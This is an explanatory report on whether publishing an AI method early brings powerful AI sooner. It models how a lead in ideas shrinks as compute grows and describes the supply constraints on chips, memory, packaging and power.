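# Why an early start in AI research may not bring powerful AI sooner when compute sets the pace

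## The claim that an early idea may not bring powerful AI sooner

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power (compute) and on ideas, meaning better methods for building and training AI systems. If someone finds an idea earlier than the field otherwise would have, more powerful systems may arrive sooner, or they may arrive no sooner because they still have to wait for chips, data centers, electricity and funding.

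In a hypothetical case, a team working on AI safety develops a training method that makes language models better at following instructions and also happens to halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. The team publishes it in January. Without the team's work, a commercial lab would have published the same method in July. Three years after the January paper, a company trains a much more capable model. The paper may have brought that model forward by six months, by a few days, or not at all.

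A head start is how much earlier an idea arrives than it otherwise would have. The team's head start is the six months from January to July. A head start washes out when its effect on the dates of later milestones shrinks towards zero.

Measuring that effect means comparing what happened with the January paper to what would have happened without it. We can observe only the first, so we cannot measure the difference directly. Comparing models from before and after the paper does not help much, since models would have improved over those years anyway. Records of past models have a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, points out that they do not show what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, tenfold with the techniques of its day.

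### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

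More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and so do better methods. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "algorithmic progress" to mean developing increasingly efficient algorithms. Epoch AI prefers "software progress", because much of the improvement may come from better training data. Both measure this progress by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute. In a statistical analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year.

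For a single method, the saving has a name, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. The invented method has a gain of two. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so for a training run of 10^25 FLOP:

- Old method: 10^25 FLOP × 1 = 10^25 effective FLOP
- New method: 10^25 FLOP × 2 = 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP

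This arithmetic assumes the method is worth a factor of two at every size of training run. Epoch AI warns that this is a simplification, because some methods help more in larger runs.

Labs also use computing power to find methods. Research compute is the computing power they spend on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving users. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas are good, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth running. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back a future model both by limiting its final training run and by slowing the search for the methods that go into it.

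### The argument

The case for thinking that the January paper leaves the later date unchanged rests on five premises.

1. Hardware arrives on a schedule. Chips, data centers and power become available on dates that companies and suppliers largely fix well in advance.
2. The early idea does not move that schedule.
3. Others would soon have found the idea.
4. Having the idea early does not speed up the search for further ideas.
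5. Compute limits the later milestone: nobody can train the more capable model until enough hardware exists.

If all five hold, the milestone arrives on the same date with or without the head start, and only the order of discoveries changes.

In the invented case, anyone who has read the paper can train with twice the effective compute between January and July, so a milestone that falls within those months may well come sooner. The commercial lab would have released the method in July anyway. From then on, the chips and methods are the same with or without the early paper, so a milestone three years later would come on the same date either way. The early paper still changes the order of events, because people have the method while models are smaller and chips scarcer, and before other discoveries that would otherwise have come first.

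The premise that compute limits the milestone matters because the other premises will rarely hold exactly. If they did, both histories would have the same chips and the same ideas from July onward, and the model would arrive on the same date whatever the bottleneck was. But suppose the January paper leads someone to one further idea a month early. If the milestone can't be reached until a data center opens in the third year, the date doesn't change. If the chips are already available and that idea is what's missing, the milestone comes a month earlier.

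However, ideas and chips can partly substitute for each other, which is the notion behind effective compute. A good enough idea shrinks the data center that the milestone requires, and a smaller data center may already exist. So the claim that compute limits the milestone holds fully only if no idea that the head start is likely to bring would remove the wait for a larger one.

The argument also depends on someone else finding the idea soon. The commercial lab in the example was six months behind. If it had been four years behind, only one of the two histories would have had the safety team's method when the milestone came due, and the argument would not apply. Even when two groups work on the same idea at the same time, the question is not fully settled, because the researchers who would have found the method in July can now spend the spring on something else.

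Safety researchers have discussed that last way for an early idea to speed up the search for more ideas. Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, proposed that making AI more capable now, while computing power is scarcer, gives people longer to study the systems before they become dangerous. One commenter replied that if deep learning, the approach behind today's models, had started earlier, people would have had more time to learn how it works while compute was limited. But they would also have spent more hours finding new techniques, which would probably have brought powerful AI sooner. Another commenter said the proposal made sense only if something other than research was the bottleneck. This commenter doubted that hardware was, guessing that the world already had enough hardware for superhuman AI and lacked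 only the algorithms.

More recently, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. On its own, this counts against the claim that compute sets the pace. But Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If finding algorithms takes large amounts of research compute, the supply of chips could still govern the timing of powerful AI by limiting how fast researchers find better algorithms.

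An early idea could still speed up the hardware schedule, because an impressive advance can attract investors who then pay for more chips. This possibility is central to a long dispute over whether training with human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped develop, hastened the boom that followed ChatGPT.

### A fixed schedule is not a fixed amount

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that compute grows on a schedule that an early idea cannot change, or that compute stays at a fixed amount. People sometimes confuse the two, but a head start has different consequences in each case.

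Suppose the largest training run in January uses 10^26 FLOP, and a certain milestone needs eight times as much effective compute. Suppose also that the compute available for the largest run doubles every six months on a fixed schedule. If nobody ever finds the new method, the milestone arrives after 18 months, when compute has grown eightfold. With the method, compute has to grow only fourfold, so the milestone arrives after 12 months, six months sooner. That date is the same whether the safety team publishes the method in January or the commercial lab publishes it in July, because everyone has it by the end of the year either way.

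If compute stays fixed at 10^26 FLOP, the whole eightfold improvement must come from methods, which means three methods that each provide a doubling. In this example, the field would find them in months 6, 18 and 30 without the safety team, reaching the milestone in month 30. The team instead delivers the first method in month 0. If researchers can start looking for each method only once they have the previous one, and each search takes a year, the discoveries move to months 0, 12 and 24, and the milestone arrives six months earlier. If the other two methods would still be found in months 18 and 30, the milestone stays in month 30.

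If compute is frozen, waiting alone does not bring powerful AI closer, so the outcome depends on the premise about the search for further ideas. If compute grows on a schedule, waiting brings more chips, which partly substitute for ideas. In real cases, compute grows and ideas build on one another, so working out how much of a head start remains requires a formal model.

A freeze would also affect the search itself, though researchers disagree about how. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models what happens when AI systems supply ever more research labor while compute stays constant. Software progress speeds up, but only up to a limit, which is about 32 times today's pace in one illustration. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the time horizon, the length of task, measured in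 human working time, that an AI system can complete. They assume that investment in compute also feeds algorithmic progress. In their model, the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The model can't serve as evidence against a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more hardware, because its assumptions rule one out.

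The world currently looks much closer to one where compute grows on a schedule than one where it is frozen. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending doesn't directly measure the number of chips, but growth this large leaves little doubt that compute is increasing.

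One company's compute can also grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs, so they have room to grow by taking a larger share. Once they hold most of it, perhaps within a few years, their growth would follow total chip production more closely. For now, this weakens the first two premises, because a lab with a promising new method may be able to outbid other users for existing chips even if it cannot speed up chip production.

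A freeze could result from policy. Barnett notes proposals for governments to require reports of training runs above certain compute thresholds, monitor those runs and potentially ban them. A ban would fix the size of the largest permitted run. The world's stock of chips could still grow, and labs could use the new chips for experiments and for serving users. Compute for final training runs would then be fixed while research compute stayed on a schedule, which is close to the situation where an early idea is most likely to matter.

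### Why safety researchers asked

Some safety researchers have acted on the belief that head starts last. In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". A later forum post, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, attributes the policy to concern about short timelines and about advancing AI capabilities. Whether such caution makes sense depends on how much of a head start lasts. If none of it does, holding back the January paper deprives everyone of six months of use and outside scrutiny of the method, and delays nothing three years later. If all of it does, publishing takes six months from the time available to prepare for the later model, and a method with only modest safety benefits might be better kept private. If a tenth of it does, publishing takes away about 18 days, which the team can weigh against the method's benefits.

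## How a lead in ideas shrinks when compute grows on a fixed schedule

How much of the safety team's six-month lead remains depends on how compute and ideas combine to produce a milestone. At one extreme, a milestone requires a certain amount of compute and a certain set of ideas, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. At the other extreme, a better method lets a developer reach the milestone with less compute. Real milestones probably fall somewhere in between, but the extremes are easy to work through. The model below is a simplification made for this report, although its main equation is standard in the economics of research. In both cases, it assumes that having the idea early doesn't change when compute arrives.

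### When a milestone needs both

Suppose a company can train a certain model only once it has a data center of a given size and knows every method in the recipe. The milestone then arrives on the later of two dates:

milestone date = the later of (compute date, idea date)

Suppose the milestone needs both the data center, which opens in January 2028, and one last idea, which researchers would find in July 2028. The milestone then arrives in July. If researchers instead find the idea nine months earlier, in October 2027, the company still has to wait for the data center, and the milestone arrives in January 2028. The nine-month head start brings the milestone forward by only six months, because the idea goes unused for the other three.

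In general, if d is the length of the head start:

- If the idea date is the later one, the gain is d or the gap between the two dates, whichever is smaller.
- If the compute date is the later one, the gain is zero, however large d is.

A head start brings powerful AI sooner only if it also speeds up the discovery of the last idea needed. If powerful AI requires four methods and the one found early would otherwise have come third, the arrival date doesn't change unless having that method early helps someone find the fourth sooner.

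Nobody knows these dates in advance. The expected gain from a short head start of length d is roughly d times the probability that the ideas arrive after the compute. Someone who thinks that probability is 30% should expect a ten-day head start to bring powerful AI about three days sooner. The commenter who guessed that the world already had enough hardware for superhuman AI would put the probability near 100% and expect to gain nearly all ten days.

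### When better ideas can replace compute

Now suppose the milestone arrives when effective compute, A × C, reaches some threshold, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Every early idea then helps at least a little at first, because it lowers the training compute the milestone requires, but the help may not last.

That depends on how people find ideas. Suppose algorithms improve at a speed given by

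dA/dt = R(t) × h(A)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises. R(t) is the research input, meaning the experiments, researchers and other resources that speed up research. In this model it depends only on the calendar date. The function h(A) describes how productive that input is, given what people already know. It can reflect ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and also each advance making the next one easier because AI systems help with the research.

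Several published models have this form. Whitfill and colleagues set R to experimental compute raised to some power and h to a power of A. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, uses nearly the same equation with research spending as the input. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to the capability of the best model instead of to efficiency, with compute doubling every six months.

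Suppose that at time t0 the field has the methods it would otherwise have had at t0 + d. Its lead is the research it would still have to do without the head start. The amount of research in that lead stays the same, because research input from t0 onward is the same with or without the head start. But that amount of research takes less time as compute grows. If labs next year can do in six weeks what takes them six months now, a six-month lead now will be a six-week lead next year.

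In symbols, dividing the equation by h(A) gives

dA / h(A) = R(t) dt

The left side depends only on how good the algorithms are and the right side only on the calendar. Getting from one level of efficiency to another therefore takes a fixed total of research input, whenever the work happens. A lead of d at t0 amounts to roughly d × R(t0) of that input. If the lead at a later time t is L(t), it amounts to roughly L(t) × R(t). The two amounts are equal, so

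L(t) ≈ d × R(t0) / R(t)

The lead halves every time research input doubles.

The lead in time does not depend on h(A). Gan likewise finds that the paper's results about timing hold for any positive research-productivity function. Better AI does speed up AI research in this model, through h, but both histories follow the same path. One reaches each point on the path before the other, and the time between them shrinks, even though the lead in efficiency can widen. Six months gained now therefore do not become more than six months later, contrary to the common intuition that compounding lengthens an early lead. The lead in time would grow beyond d only if research input fell or the early idea itself raised research input.

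A pause is the reverse of a head start, and Gan gives an exact formula for its effect. A lab stops capability research for some months while its stock of chips keeps growing, then resumes with more compute than before. In Gan's scenario, research capacity doubles every year and uninterrupted development takes 18 months. Those 18 months amount to about 1.83 times as much research as the first year alone. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months starts with twice the capacity and completes the same amount of research by about month 23. The pause delays the next milestone by the full 12 months but the final one by only about five.

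The same economist, Gan, applies related equations to rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a leading country stops advancing while a follower six months behind continues. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at once, 8.6 months if both countries first pause for a year, and 5.7 months if they pause for two, although the capability gap is the same each time. Catch-up time would fall faster if the follower relied only on its own research. At first, it gets about four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and in the model this learning doesn't speed up as compute grows.

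Whitfill and colleagues use the same result to justify ignoring temporary departures of algorithmic progress from its long-run trend. They note that half of any departure disappears within months as long as compute keeps growing as fast as it has. In their equations, that half-life equals the doubling time of research input, and they point out that it would lengthen if compute growth slowed.

If R is flat, a six-month lead in ideas remains a six-month lead, as in the earlier example with frozen compute. The same would hold in a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. The acceleration would come entirely from h while R stayed flat, so a field six months ahead would reach every stage six months sooner. The arguments for expecting head starts to fade are therefore weakest in the scenario that many safety researchers worry about most. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The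 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate very roughly that AI's contribution to its own research was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs, though it appeared to be strengthening.

### From a lead in ideas to an earlier milestone

A milestone moves by less than the lead in ideas, because on an earlier date there is less compute to go with those ideas.

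Let gA and gC be the logarithmic growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which each multiplies in a year. A lead of L provides an extra gA × L of growth in effective compute. Bringing the milestone forward by x gives up x years of ordinary growth in both algorithms and compute, or (gA + gC) × x. The milestone arrives when the two balance:

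x = L × gA / (gA + gC)

Substituting the earlier result for L gives the gain for a milestone that arrives at time T:

gain ≈ d × [R(t0) / R(T)] × [gA / (gA + gC)]

The first bracket is the washing out, and the second is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms.

Suppose the field has a six-month lead across the whole algorithmic frontier, meaning it has today every method it would otherwise have had in six months. That is far more than any one paper could provide. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and that training compute and research input each grow fourfold a year. Fourfold is a round number, a little below the roughly fivefold annual growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models.

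Then gA is the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79, and gC is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Algorithms supply 1.79 / 3.18, or 56%, of the growth in effective compute. If a milestone is close enough to reach immediately with the lead, the gain is 56% of six months, or 3.4 months. A year later, research input is four times as large, and the gain falls to a quarter of its initial size, about 26 days. After two years it is a sixteenth, about six days.

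Fourfold growth in research input may be too high, because doubling the compute available for experiments need not double the speed of research. Experiments overlap, and someone has to think of what to test. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed. With a slightly lower exponent of 0.45, fourfold growth in compute raises research input by 4^0.45, or 1.87 times a year. The lead then lasts considerably longer:

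| Time from the head start to the milestone | Gain if research input grows 4x a year | Gain if it grows 1.87x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |
| One year | 26 days | 55 days |
| Two years | 6 days | 30 days |
| Three years | 2 days | 16 days |

The figure of 1.87 covers only compute. Cunningham and colleagues also count human researchers and the computing power used to run AI systems that do research, weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If a lab is hiring quickly as well as buying chips, its research input grows faster than 1.87 times a year, and the lead shrinks sooner than the right-hand column indicates.

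The table uses an approximation that holds research input constant over the six months of skipped research. With fourfold annual growth, input doubles in that time, so the field has skipped more work than the approximation includes. Solving the equation exactly gives a remaining lead of 33 days after one year and nine days after two with fourfold growth, and 59 and 33 days in the slower case. The approximation is very close for leads of a few weeks.

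When research input is flat, the lead in ideas stays at six months, but the milestone may still come much less than six months sooner. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate the example implies, algorithmic progress slows and compute accounts for more of the total progress. A milestone two years away then comes about six weeks sooner. If training compute also stops growing, the milestone comes the full six months sooner.

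### A single idea, repeated or redirected

Most decisions about publishing concern one method rather than a whole frontier. A method that improves efficiency by 10% has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1, and the natural logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.095. Effective compute in the example grows at a logarithmic rate of 3.18 a year, so at first the method is worth about 0.095/3.18 = 0.03 years, or 11 days. How that changes over time depends on the people who would have found the method later.

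Other labs may find the same idea themselves, perhaps because the first lab kept it secret or because it follows from work they are doing for other reasons. By the day they would have found it without the head start, the history with the head start and the one without it have the same methods, and the lead is gone. This happens even if research input is flat. Until that day, a milestone can come up to 11 days sooner. A longer head start extends the period in which this can happen, but has no effect on later milestones.

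The researchers who would have found the method later may instead read about it and turn to other problems. By the day they would have found it, the field has both the method and whatever they worked on instead. The effort they saved is a lead of the kind in the formula, which shrinks as research input grows but never quite reaches zero. If their new problem is as fruitful as the old one, the 11-day lead shrinks after a year to about three days if research input grows fourfold annually, or about six days if it grows 1.87 times.

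When an early discovery frees other researchers to work on another problem, the gain depends much more on how much work it saves them than on how many months early it came. A method published two years before a rival would have found it saves the rival the entire search if they haven't started looking, but at most a third of it if they are two thirds of the way through. The gain is also smaller if the next-best problem is less promising, which seems likely, since researchers presumably chose the first problem for a reason.

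By the same arithmetic, the January paper's twofold gain is initially worth about 80 days. If the commercial lab repeats the discovery in July, a milestone due three years after the paper still arrives on the same date. If the lab instead redirects all the effort it would have spent on repeating the discovery, that milestone arrives about one day sooner with fourfold growth in research input, or 12 days sooner with 1.87-fold growth.

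Complete repetition is probably rare for a published idea, because people other than its discoverers can learn from it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post about the dangers of speeding up AI, sets out the conditions under which an early advance would have no effect on capabilities beyond the point where others would have caught up. An impressive demonstration must not lead anyone to spend more money earlier, and people who had longer to work with the better systems must gain no further insights from them. The second condition excludes insights from redirected effort and from using a method for six months and noticing how to improve it. Both kinds of early insight add to the lead in ideas, but that addition shrinks with the rest as research input grows, while extra money can have a more lasting effect.

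### What breaks the formulas

The formula for a milestone that needs both compute and ideas fails if a better method lets the company use a smaller data center than the one it is waiting for, because the compute date then comes earlier too. The A × C formula can fail for the opposite reason, when no available efficiency improvement can make up for missing hardware. For example, a company might need a certain amount of memory to run the model at all.

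Multiplying A by C also assumes, for simplicity, that a method is worth the same factor at every size of training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the sources of past progress and found that much of the gain appears only with larger amounts of compute. If such a method is discovered early, it may be worth very little during its head start. It may become very valuable later, but by then others would have found it.

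The fraction of compute a method saves can also depend on what else has improved. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that a lab needs to train a model. If one uses a fifth of the total compute, halving that amount saves a tenth overall. If researchers later make the other process use much less compute, the same method would save a larger fraction of the total. If they instead keep improving only the first process, further improvements to it save smaller and smaller fractions.

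The formula for the shrinking lead separates research input from existing knowledge, but the two interact. For example, AI systems that are good at research may be of limited use until there are enough chips to run their experiments. The basic result doesn't depend on separating the two. How much a small lead shrinks depends on how much faster researchers could do the same research next year than this year, starting from the same knowledge. If they could do it twice as fast, the lead halves.

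However, more chips won't always make the same research faster. A training run may have to last three months for technical reasons, and experiments may have to happen in order because each depends on the result of the last. In these cases, extra compute lets a lab explore more directions at once but doesn't bring any particular discovery closer. For that part of research, R is effectively flat and a head start persists. I expect this to matter most for ideas that come in long chains, and least for improvements that labs find by trying many variations in parallel.

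The model also treats the field as a single researcher who learns everything at once. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same simplification in its model of AI progress, but notes that companies can keep some algorithmic and data improvements to themselves. In practice, a new method first helps whoever has it. If that is a lab well behind the frontier, the date of the next frontier milestone may not change until the method spreads, which takes time. In Gan's example of two countries, the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader.

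Labs train large models at intervals, so a six-day lead usually won't change a model's release date. Occasionally it will let a method into a training run that the method would otherwise have just missed, bringing a capability forward by months. The six days are best read as an average over many cases of both kinds.

The argument fails most seriously when the early idea changes the amount of compute. If better AI only makes each unit of research more productive, h already covers the effect and the lead still disappears. But if a company earns more because it has a better product and spends the money on additional chips, it can keep using those chips for research and training after everyone else has found the original idea. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop from capabilities to revenue to compute, and in *GATE*, investment responds to what AI can do.

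Even a small lasting increase in compute can outlast a much larger lead in ideas. Suppose an early advance permanently raises both research input and training compute by 1%, in the example where each grows fourfold a year. The larger training runs bring milestones forward by about 1.1 days. The additional research adds about another 1.5 days, which build up over the first couple of years. The total gain then stays at about 2.6 days for as long as compute remains 1% higher. By comparison, the lead from the 10% method with redirected effort starts at 11 days, falls to about the same level after one year, and is less than a day after two.

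## Why chips, data centers and power cannot be expanded quickly

An early idea has its most lasting effect if it increases the supply of compute. That requires chipmakers, memory makers, builders and power companies to deliver more than they had planned, which takes most of them at least a year.

AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest step in the supply chain, as Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips*. A lab that wants 100,000 more chips than it has ordered can use an existing design from Nvidia, Google or another designer. But one company has to make the processors and another the memory, and then someone has to join the two, build the servers, and find a building with enough electricity to run them.

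### The processor

Chip factories, called fabs, print many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI processors, whoever designs them. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A fab that TSMC began building in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

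New manufacturing processes take even longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity for it and reach high-volume production. TSMC plans to start volume production with its next major process, A14, in 2028. If A14 fits that timeline, work on it began around the time ChatGPT appeared, or earlier.

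A surge in demand does little to speed up new fabs, as TSMC's recent record shows. In April 2026 the company was adding three fabs for its 3-nanometer process, which AI chips use heavily. It expected volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. Over the next six months it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from above 30% to about 44%. 张's *台积电法说会*, an article with a transcript of the October earnings call, reports that TSMC had brought Arizona forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027. The other two dates had not changed.

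TSMC had also decided to build a fourth fab, in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is about 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is quick by Wei's rule, perhaps because TSMC already has a cluster of fabs there. The new fab will still start production too late to add to the supply of chips in 2027.

TSMC can raise output sooner in other ways. It is converting tools from its older 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer production, shifting production between processes, and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. These steps can help within months, but the gains are limited, and a converted tool no longer makes 5-nanometer chips. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year.

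A chipmaker's sales can grow much faster than its capacity, because customers move to newer and more expensive wafers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its investment budget the same in October. TSMC had already raised that budget in July, from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but it links higher spending to growth in later years.

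Fabs also need equipment, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip features. In July TSMC expected no bottleneck in its expansion because it books tools well in advance, but by October it described the supply of tools as tight. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion for 2028.

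Some of the delay is deliberate, because an unneeded fab would cost TSMC billions of dollars. TSMC's Wei told analysts that every customer honestly reports how much it needs, but that the total is still wrong because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand before it builds. A lab with an exciting new method can't expect one larger order to persuade TSMC to build a fab.

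### Memory and packaging

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. According to Epoch AI, HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

By October 2025, SK Hynix had settled its 2026 HBM supply with its main customers, and it expected HBM to stay scarce even in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A lab that made a discovery in November 2025 would have found most of SK Hynix's output for the next year already promised. Ordinary memory was scarce too, because manufacturers were giving HBM priority.

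SK Hynix opened its M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, ahead of schedule and expected it to add to HBM output from 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. The boom in demand brought the opening forward, but the company had already spent two years building the fab, and it was nearly finished. Opening a fab early at that stage is much easier than building a new one.

TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in a single package, with much denser wiring than a circuit board allows. Wei said in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging technology, because TSMC could sell more wafers if another company packaged some of them. A packaging plant is probably quicker to build than a fab, because packaging involves larger features than processors do, but the shortage shows that TSMC had not been able to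 expand quickly enough.

Epoch AI finds that companies usually sell a finished chip only weeks or months after manufacturers make and package its main parts. A chip that Nvidia sells in the second quarter, for example, may contain a processor, memory and packaging from the first.

### Servers, buildings and electricity

Manufacturers such as Foxconn install the chips in servers and racks along with networking, cooling and power equipment. This work doesn't require a fab's near-atomic precision, so companies can probably expand it within months if they can get the parts. Labs still can't use a chip as soon as Nvidia records its sale, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adjusts for that lag when estimating OpenAI's compute.

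Data centers also go up faster than fabs, and a large one could be running before a TSMC fab started on the same day had produced any chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research based on satellite images and building permits, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

A data center also needs electricity. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. By late 2025, the world's AI data centers had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would need about 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

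An operator can take that power from the grid or generate it on site. Before connecting a large new customer, a utility has to check whether the local network can carry the load. It may then have to build substations or transmission lines, which can take years. An operator may be able to start sooner with gas turbines or engines on site, but it has to obtain the machines, fuel and permits. Epoch AI warns that chips will sit in warehouses if neither route provides enough power.

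TSMC doesn't want customers to store the chips it makes, so it sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at data centers in the United States. Wei reported in October 2026 that the cloud companies were well prepared. According to 박, TSMC concluded that chip demand would exceed supply even after allowing for power and customers' finances, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

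TSMC had a reason to sound confident, because chip stocks were falling that day and investors doubted that AI companies could keep spending at this rate. But TSMC is also investing its own money based on this judgment. The evidence suggests that in 2026 the supply of chips limited the world's total computing capacity more than electricity did, although a slow grid connection could still delay any one site.

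### What happens when buyers offer more

Supply is inelastic in the short run if it hardly rises over the next year or two, however much buyers offer to pay.

Suppose chipmakers can deliver 100,000 AI chips this year at $30,000 each. One lab buys 20,000 of them, and everyone else buys 80,000. The lab then finds a method that makes each chip more useful to it, so it would now buy 40,000 at the old price. Total demand at that price is now 120,000, so the price rises. For each extra $1,000, the lab buys 500 fewer chips and the other buyers 1,500 fewer. Chipmakers get another 2,000 chips out of their factories.

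| | Before the discovery | Later that year | Once new factories open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $30,000 | $39,000 | $30,000 |
| The lab's chips | 20,000 | 35,500 | 40,000 |
| Other buyers' chips | 80,000 | 66,500 | 80,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 102,000 | 120,000 |

The price rises by 30% but the total number of chips rises by only 2%, so the elasticity of supply is about 0.07 (2% divided by 30%). The lab's purchases still rise by more than three quarters, because 13,500 of its 15,500 extra chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers. The last column shows the result if new factories can eventually make chips at the original cost.

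The memory market has behaved somewhat like this. S&P Global (2026) reports that SK Hynix's net income in the second quarter of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, and that prices were the main driver of earnings. Its HBM shipments were 7.4% below what analysts had expected. Prices may not explain the whole jump in profit, since net income was nearly double the forecasts while revenue was slightly below them.

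Memory output was also growing. SK Hynix expected to ship about 10% more DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, in the following quarter. At that rate, shipments would grow by 46% in a year. Part of this growth was expected before the latest price rises. In October 2025, the company was already forecasting growth of more than 20% for 2026, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025).

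TSMC relies less on price to decide who gets its wafers. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC works with them to allocate wafers. The company also denies favoring any customer. A lab therefore can't get all the wafers it wants just by outbidding everyone else, but it may be able to pay a cloud company for chips that would otherwise have gone to another customer.

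How much extra supply buyers can get depends on how long they can wait:

- **Within months:** labs can rent or buy chips from other users, TSMC can convert tools and raise the output of existing fabs, server makers can add assembly lines, and memory makers can open a nearly finished plant early.
- **In one to two years:** operators can build large data centers, and TSMC can sometimes add a fab at an established site.
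- **In three to five years:** TSMC can build a fab from nothing and bring it to full output.
- **In five to seven years:** TSMC can develop a new process and bring it to high volume.

The wait for electricity depends on the site. A data center with spare grid capacity nearby may have power as soon as the building is finished, while one that needs a new transmission line may wait much longer.

More money would do little to shorten the longer waits. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier labs' compute. Chip factories could do little to meet any extra demand during the January paper's six-month head start, because their output for the year was mostly settled before the paper came out. The head start could still affect what companies order for later years if the paper's idea brings in enough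 money.

### How fast the total grows

Supply can be inelastic and still grow very fast, as long as the growth was already planned. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its estimate for the period since 2022 is 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of 8-bit calculations per second.

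Epoch AI calculated both growth figures from quarterly sales, although it presents the higher one as growth in total available capacity. The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

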